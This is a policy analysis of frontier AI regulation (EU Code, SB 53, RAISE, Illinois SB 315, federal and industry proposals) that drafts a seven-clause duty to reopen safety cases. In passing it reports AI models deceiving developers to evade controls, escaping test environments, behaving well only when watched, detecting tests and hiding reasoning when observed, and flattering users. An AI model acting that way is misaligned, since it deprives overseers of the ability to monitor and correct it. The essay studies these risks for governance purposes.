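The exemption for unchanged models addresses much of developers' potential objection that a fixed date produces paperwork when nothing has happened, and that updates should instead follow major shifts in risk. The exemption may even be too generous, because if outsiders build better scaffolding for an old model, its developer could argue that the model itself hasn't changed.

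The Code also requires developers to look for problems, which reduces the advantage of not knowing about them. Developers must monitor their models after release and give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's conditions, and they normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. Evaluators might therefore test a model for dangerous biological capabilities even if its developer would prefer not to.

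Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, require access to a model and order a recall. Article 101 of the AI Act also lets it impose fines. The maximum fine for a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion would be $300 million. These powers are only months old, so developers can't yet know how strictly the AI Office will interpret "materially undermined" or "reasonable".

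### OpenAI's version of the rules

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28 to explain how it meets the EU Code and California's law. Its older Preparedness Framework still describes its own approach to severe risks, including practices that go beyond the law. The new framework shows how a duty can change when a company turns it into procedure.

| | EU Code | OpenAI's framework |
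|---|---|---|
| Every six months | Give the AI Office an updated report | "Determine whether to update" the report |
| Exemption for unchanged models | Capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed | Capabilities have not "materially" changed |
| Exemption for a coming release | The developer will market a more capable model within a month | OpenAI plans to release one within a month |
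| Incidents given as examples of triggers | Serious incidents and near misses, including those involving similar models | A serious incident |

If OpenAI sends the AI Office a report on January 10, the AI Office should have a new one by July 10 under the Code, unless an exemption applies. Under OpenAI's wording, the company only has to decide by July 10 whether to write a new report.

The change that made GPT-4o flatter its users affected its behavior more than its capabilities. If a covered model changed in the same way, OpenAI's wording could exempt the company from a six-month update that the Code would require. A planned release might also exempt the company, even if the release is then dropped. For example, OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped that release. If an update had been due in mid-September, the plan might have exempted the company from it.

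These differences may be less serious than they look. OpenAI describes the document as the public summary of a framework it maintains for the EU, so the full version may be stricter. Signatories must also follow the Code even if their public summaries are looser. But outsiders can hold OpenAI only to what it has published, and the public version promises these updates only for models subject to the EU AI Act, with no equivalent promise to American customers.

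Other parts of the framework follow the Code closely. OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions in which that reasoning may fail. It treats the results of a single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do. If the remaining risk is too high, it doesn't deploy the model without further safeguards.

OpenAI is vaguer about how it would notice a change. It "may from time to time" run lighter tests, for example when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have changed. Tests that are run only on suspicion won't reveal a change that nobody suspects. The Code also allows triggers based on time or computing power, which don't depend on suspicion.

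### California's release-day report

California's *SB 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" the deployment of a new or substantially modified model. The report must summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card containing this information meets the requirement.

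SB 53 allows a developer to publish the report at the same time as it releases the model. The law is still stricter than some companies' past practice, because it forbids late or missing reports for any model it covers. A company might try to avoid this requirement by calling an early public version "experimental", because the law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model. That argument would be weak if ordinary customers were using the model for their own work.

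SB 53 deals with the release decision only indirectly, by requiring large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. California can enforce a specific promise, such as one that a named committee will review the assessment before any launch date is set, but it has little to enforce if the company promises a review "as appropriate".

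The law therefore gives cautious company lawyers a reason to remove firm promises, and it may encourage more of the vague language that Stelling and colleagues found. The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk partly addresses this, though it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

The maximum penalty is also low. The developer in the earlier example would owe its customers $20 million for a late launch, so it would save money by launching on time without the report and paying a $1 million fine, unless the state found many separate violations.

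After release, SB 53 requires reporting but no reassessment. None of the four invented findings would in itself oblige the developer to revise its transparency report, because the developer hasn't modified the model. It would have to act only if its own framework required this or if the finding amounted to a "critical safety incident". That term covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to the model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
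- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. Such a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- Loss of control of the model causes death or injury.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. Behavior in a test designed to provoke such deception doesn't count.

Under this narrow definition, California might not have required a report on the break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody is known to have been hurt, so the answer would probably depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI and how much more dangerous the deception showed them to be. The EU Code, by contrast, requires an initial report within five days when a model's involvement leads to a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody is hurt.

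SB 53 goes further than the EU Code on internal use in one respect. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule they set. This gives the state information about models that may never go on sale. But the value of a summary depends on the underlying assessment, and SB 53 lets the developer decide in its framework how to assess these risks. The summaries are confidential, so outside researchers can't check them.

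The law also helps warnings reach decision-makers. It forbids developers to retaliate against employees responsible for managing safety risks who report a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and must normally show the reports and responses to their officers and directors at least once a quarter. Directors are therefore less likely to be as poorly informed as the minister in *Bracking*, although quarterly updates may be too slow for an urgent warning.

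### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's law, including the rule that developers may publish the report at the same time as they release the model. The main difference is that New York can monitor developers more closely. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and they need the state's agreement to use a different schedule for their internal-use summaries.

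New York also forbids large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which covers the company's identity, owners, addresses and contacts. A developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if that information changes materially. A new danger in the model doesn't trigger a renewal. The Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so it may eventually require more information.

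The legislature's original bill would have gone further by prohibiting a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the final law follows California's instead. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes came after pressure from the technology industry, while the bill's sponsors wanted stronger protections.

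Hochul's concern was reasonable, because a company can't easily tell in advance what a court would consider an unreasonable risk. But the final law addresses this by letting each company write most of the specifics itself. It also no longer includes the one rule that would have applied directly to the decision to release a model.

Illinois adopted the same basic duties in July 2026 and added an annual audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this independent verification with earlier laws' reliance on documents that developers write themselves. In its engrossed version, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out how the audit works:

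1. From 2028, a large developer hires an auditor with expertise in frontier-model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.
2. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published.
3. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls.
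4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

An auditor could check records that outsiders rarely see. For example, a developer's framework might require a safety committee to review test results before executives approve a launch. The auditor can compare the dates of the committee's meeting and the approval. If the approval came first, the public could learn that the review was a formality.

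The audit could come months after the release, however, and it tests compliance rather than the model's safety, so a developer with a weak framework could pass every year. The auditor might recommend better procedures, but SB 315, like the laws in California and New York, doesn't require the developer to reconsider a model when new evidence undermines its assessment. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

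Lawyers who advise companies tend to emphasize the similarities among the three laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that together they effectively create a national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in all three states. A developer can probably meet most of the duties with one framework and one report per model. The overlap saves money and makes the documents easier to compare, but it also repeats California's main omission in the other two states.

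Timing is less uniform, and law firms disagree about when the Illinois duties begin. Wilson Sonsini expects most of them to apply from January 2027, with only the safety framework and audit delayed until 2028. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, puts the transparency reports in 2028 as well. The engrossed text doesn't give those reports a later date, which supports Wilson Sonsini's reading.

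### Federal testing by invitation

The US federal government relies mainly on cooperation. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release, but they can decline. Thirty days could be enough to find a serious fault and postpone a launch, so this is better timing than a report on release day. But the government hasn't published its framework for the tests, so outsiders can't tell which results would count against a release or whether anyone would repeat the tests after release.

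On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord resembles the Illinois audit but has no legal force, so a company that ignores it risks only embarrassment or the government's displeasure, though that displeasure can harm a company, as it did Anthropic in the case of Fable 5.

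Federal law could still replace the state rules. The Trump administration has been promoting comprehensive federal legislation to replace differing state laws, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. A single statute would spare companies from meeting several deadlines for the same incident. If Congress copied only the duties the states already share, developers would still have no general duty to reassess a released model. Amodei's proposals for legislation would at least move the first assessment up to the start of training.

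## How a duty to reopen could be written for AI developers

The duties to reopen described earlier mostly bind public bodies, such as the Army Corps of Engineers, or companies that need a government's permission to operate, such as drug makers. Most AI developers are neither. An American company can train and sell a frontier model without anyone's approval, so a court has no official decision to set aside and a regulator has no permission to withdraw. The duty would have to be created another way. Lawmakers could write it into a statute or attach it to a new kind of approval. An auditor or industry body could make it a rule for the developers it oversees. A developer could also bind itself through a contract, or through a public promise that a regulator can enforce.

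### A statute

Only a statute can bind a developer that makes no voluntary commitments. The EU's Code already commits signatories to repeating their assessment when their reasons for accepting a risk no longer hold. American proposals focus on when a developer starts something new.

On November 30, 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for federal legislation. Developers would have to assess a model's risks at the start of training, at the start of internal use and at release, according to Mynavi News. Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would also test models, and independent evaluators would work inside each company. The government could use what Amodei calls a "well-defined administrative process" to block a training run, internal use or a release that posed an unacceptable risk. It could also stop models that reached a set level of capability without matching safeguards.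 A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.

If a researcher broke a model's safeguards four months after its release, none of the three assessments would be due. The government could block the model, but it would first have to learn of the problem and work out for itself whether the developer's argument still held. Congress could close this gap by adding one sentence that requires developers to repeat the assessment when an important fact behind it is no longer true.

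The waiting period would help a little, because bad findings could arrive before the model helps to build its successor. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports it but estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, even on generous assumptions. The wait would be more useful for gathering evidence than for slowing AI down, since some faults show up quickly, as when users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days.

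MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* criticizes the bill, which would set up a federal program to evaluate advanced AI, for not requiring companies to disclose anything before they train a model or use it internally. Without such disclosure, a regulator may not know about the decisions it would need to ask a company to reopen.

Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and to keep existing liability for negligence. He says, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes and endorses, that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from lawsuits. A developer that ignored a serious finding might then have to explain itself to a jury, even if no official had asked about it.

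### An approval

An approval gives a government more leverage, because the developer needs it to proceed and can lose it. Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed something like an approval in *People must remain in control of the future*. It argues that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds, and calls for adjustable limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. But as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out, it does not specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do. Without an enforcer, nobody could withdraw an approval if the safeguards turned out to be weak.

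Altman and Brockman would base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity is a poor trigger for reopening a safety case, because it wouldn't change if outsiders made a released model better at hacking by having it reason for longer. The essay's criterion for the first threshold, whether people can monitor the model, is more promising because a developer can measure that again at any time.

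Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to letting auditors halt a developer whose safety case doesn't convince them. He compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. He also thinks nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would make unprincipled judgments under heavy commercial pressure and companies would carry on as before "with a stamp of approval".

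Requiring the safety case before training partly answers the complaint about braking late. His other point is a strong reason not to treat an approval as proof of safety, but a weaker objection to a duty to reopen, because people can often see that an argument has failed without knowing how to write one that would succeed. For example, if a developer's case depends on a monitoring system that was switched off for three days, people can see the problem without a mature science of AI safety.

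### An industry body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It is reportedly modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

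That last feature differs greatly from FINRA. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA and approves its rules, and the law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to it. A broker that FINRA expels therefore loses its business, whereas an AI developer expelled from a voluntary club could keep selling its models. The founders would also be writing the rules that apply to them.

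A standards body could still help, probably sooner than Congress, by writing a common list of triggers and requiring members to share findings, so that a jailbreak discovered at one company prompts a check at the others. Agreements between competitors to hold back products are legally riskier. Amodei concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that some kinds of coordination on the pace of AI are legally challenging and will need government support. A rule that members must review a safety case seems easier to defend than a rule about when they may launch.

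### A contract or a public promise

The same September essay committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, an outside team with ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would check that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its models and how it trains them. Amodei took the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff.

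In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk teams have. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR still has no access to customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticize in public without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

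These terms are good, but Anthropic chose its own evaluators, and six people can read only a fraction of what a large AI company produces. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that a team this size would spend most of its time keeping up. By contrast, rotating teams of examiners oversee large banks, using procedures established over decades.

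Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describes METR's arrangement with Anthropic as binding agreements. The reported terms let METR speak but not demand that the company reconsider anything. The two sides could easily add a clause requiring Anthropic to answer within a fixed number of days if METR stated in writing that a fact behind a safety case no longer held. But normally only the parties could enforce such a clause, and an evaluator that depends on the company for access may be reluctant to sue.

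Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business practices, and the commission has used it for years against companies that broke promises in their privacy policies. If a developer publicly promises customers that it will review a safety case within 30 days of a serious finding and then doesn't, the commission could argue that it deceived them. The promise would have to be specific and matter to customers. The developer could also withdraw it for the future. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California's law alongside its own safety policy, and he infers that companies will write one document for the law and another "for real". Enforcing public promises may encourage more companies to separate the two.

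A developer and its evaluators could sign a reopening clause next month, and a standards body could copy it. A statute would still be necessary for companies that never signed, and legislators could draw on that experience when writing it.

### A draft in seven clauses

The following wording could go into any of these instruments, with "regulator" replaced by an auditor or standards body where necessary.

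1. **Record.** Before it trains a frontier model, uses it internally or releases it, the developer writes down why it believes this step is safe enough, which facts that belief depends on, which findings would stop it, and who can refuse.
2. **Triggers.** The developer looks again when any employee able to understand the problem learns of something that casts doubt on one of those facts. This includes a new analysis of old data and an incident at another company. The developer also looks again every six months.
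3. **Materiality.** A finding is material if an important fact behind the decision no longer holds, or if the developer can no longer show that it does.
4. **Time limit.** The developer decides within three days whether a finding is material. If so, it tells the regulator that day and completes a review within 30 days. Replacing the model ends the review only if no other model relies on the same fact.
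5. **Use in the meantime.** During the review, the developer limits whatever uses the doubtful fact was supposed to make safe, and it stops the model if limits aren't enough. Where the harm could be catastrophic, it does this as soon as a credible report arrives.
6. **Who may demand a review.** The regulator or an appointed outside evaluator may demand one and must give reasons. Anyone else may send evidence, and the developer must answer in writing.
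7. **Publication.** Within 30 days of finishing, the developer publishes what prompted the review, the result and the reasons. An outside evaluator sees the full version and may challenge redactions in public.

Each clause borrows from an existing body of law, and each has at least one serious alternative.

| Clause | Where the draft comes from | Alternative | Where the alternative comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
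| Record | Administrative law, which judges a decision on the reasons given at the time | The regulator must accept the record before the developer goes ahead | Offshore safety law |
| Triggers | Chemical law on what staff know, drug law on new analysis, the EU Code on six-month updates | A closed list of measurable events, such as an escape or a score above a set limit | Endangered species law |
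| Materiality | Administrative law, from the show-horse case | The risk is of a different type, or more severe or frequent, than the record stated | Drug regulation |
| Time limit | Drug labeling law, which gives companies 30 days to respond | A "reasonable" time | The EU Code |
| Use in the meantime | Pesticide law on suspension | Use continues unless the fault is serious enough to outweigh the disruption | American court practice on faulty agency decisions |
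| Who may demand a review | Chemical-site law for the regulator, pesticide law for public evidence | Anyone affected may ask a court to order a review | American environmental law |
| Publication | Illinois's audit rules and METR's terms with Anthropic | A confidential summary for the regulator | California's rules on internal use |

The materiality clause is weak if a developer lists few facts, because those facts will rarely fail. An outside evaluator should therefore check the list when the developer writes it. The drug test is a good backup, because under it an increase in risk would count even if the developer had not listed the fact that changed.

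Measurable events work better as additions to a general trigger than as replacements for it. A closed list of events leaves less to argue about, but whether the duty applies then depends on how the drafters define each event. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* makes a similar point about the EU's duty to report serious incidents, which depends on a single definition.

### Whether the draft would work

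Developers will object that this paperwork takes time away from safety work, and it could if every finding led to a full review. Suppose a company receives 200 findings a year, a quick check takes 3 hours and a full review takes 150. Full reviews of all 200 would take 30,000 hours, or about 17 people working full time. If the company quickly checks every finding and fully reviews only the 10 that turn out to be material, the total is 2,100 hours, a little more than one person's year. The saving depends on honest sorting, so the outside evaluator should read a random sample of the findings the company set aside.

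More troubling, the duty might discourage companies from learning about problems. The draft makes it harder to stay ignorant by treating what any competent employee knows as known to the company, and by setting a date for review even when nobody has reported a problem. But a written list of facts and findings would also help anyone who sues, so company lawyers will want it short and vague. Legislators could partly address this by reducing fines for developers that report early, much as American pilots can usually avoid a penalty by promptly reporting their own unintentional violations, while leaving injured people free to sue.

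Training can also hide a safety problem. A forum post about a bill in Congress, *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, notes that if every escape from a test environment requires a federal report within 72 hours, training can reduce the number of reports in two ways. It can teach the model not to try to escape, or to try only when nobody is watching. Both would look like progress, so reviewers should be reluctant to accept a low count on its own and should ask how the developer trained the model after the last escape.

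Reviews may also finish too late to matter. Anthropic had released three newer models by the time it published its report on Claude Opus 4. The draft deals with this by attaching the review to the fact in doubt instead of the model. If the old and new models depend on the same monitoring system, retiring the old one does not resolve doubts about that system.

Developers have good reason to keep some details secret. A published account of a working jailbreak would help attackers, and evaluators who also work for competitors could leak trade secrets. But Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, according to Reuters reporting carried by CNA, and a company can easily describe an embarrassing finding as a trade secret. METR's right to criticize redactions is a sensible compromise, because it lets an independent reviewer who has seen a missing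 passage tell readers if it thinks they should see it too.

Judges can't decide whether a model is likely to deceive its developer, so this draft limits courts to procedure. A court could check whether the record existed before the launch, when an employee learned of a finding, and whether the developer answered it. Technical disputes would go to the regulator. Lifland thinks contested judgments about risk are unavoidable in the current state of the science, but would still rather have a government make them than leave companies to weigh the public's interest against their own. The drawback of limiting courts to procedure, familiar from environmental law, is that a developer that met every deadline could win in court despite reaching a bad conclusion.

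### The draft applied to three cases

Under the draft, Anthropic would have needed a dated record before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It could not have finished the 60-page sabotage report it published in October by then, so the record would have been short, and it would probably have missed the file permissions problem that the team discovered later. That problem would have counted as material, because two or three parts of the argument depended on the permissions. If the team had found it on July 1, Anthropic would have had to notify the regulator by July 4, finish a review by August 3 and publish the result by September 2, eight weeks before the actual report. The model would probably have stayed on sale throughout, with limits on the internal work that the permissions were supposed to protect. The main benefit would have been a record of what the company's leaders believed in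 May.

**The suspension of Fable 5.** The draft would have required the government to explain what Amazon's researchers had found, which its directive didn't do. Since a model this good at hacking could do catastrophic harm, Anthropic would have limited it at once, perhaps by sending requests that involved code to Opus 4.8. Other customers, including foreign ones, could have kept using it. If Anthropic had received the findings on June 12, the review could have lasted until July 15, two weeks longer than the real suspension, so programmers might have been worse off. The review would have ended with an answer about the safeguards, without a negotiation over future launches.

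A contract or an industry rule wouldn't have achieved this, because neither can stop a government from using export controls. Even a statute would need to require officials to use its procedure first, except in an emergency.

The draft would have required much the same pauses that OpenAI chose for itself in August 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, but OpenAI would have had to write down more beforehand. A record made before the tests would have included the belief that the agents couldn't reach outside systems, and someone asked to defend that belief might have tested it. This is speculative, since people often write down assumptions without checking them. For the large run, OpenAI would also have had to record which results would keep that run on hold, which its announcement left out. Because the draft also covers incidents at other companies, OpenAI's competitors would have had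 to check their own test environments within days.

The draft might have mattered more a few weeks later, when OpenAI released Astra. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, safety testers found that Astra could tell it was being tested around half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway. Any safety case that relied on good behavior in tests or on readable reasoning would have lost an important premise. Under the draft, OpenAI would have had to explain before the release what it was relying on instead. It might have had a good answer, such as that its filters and access limits were enough, but outsiders could have judged that answer.

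### Competitors outside the law's reach

An American duty to reopen safety cases could delay training runs in the United States without delaying those in China. 80,000 Hours points out that since 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A statute could cover foreign companies that sell to American customers, much as European law covers American companies, but it couldn't reach a foreign laboratory that keeps its model in its own country or publishes the weights. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues that any practical plan to control the pace of AI therefore needs a policy on China. Amodei has proposed tighter export controls together with a deal that would include testing models before release.

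Reopening decisions would probably be less disruptive than this objection suggests. Most reviews would limit one use of one model for a few weeks while research continued. Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining is a larger interruption, but Lifland reports that his group's modeling estimates it will delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. The group considers this a slight underestimate. If it is roughly right, a country would lose very little of its lead by letting its developers stop to check something. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adds that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the American models they could copy or steal would be less capable. This is plausible for companies that depend on copying, but less so for any that can make the same advances themselves.

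Foreign competition can still be relevant to a particular review. If anyone can download an equally capable foreign model, blocking a jailbreak on an American one may prevent little harm, and the developer should be free to present evidence of this. The argument doesn't apply to a fault in the developer's own confinement or monitoring, because an agent that breaks out of an American company's test environment endangers other people's systems whatever models are available elsewhere.
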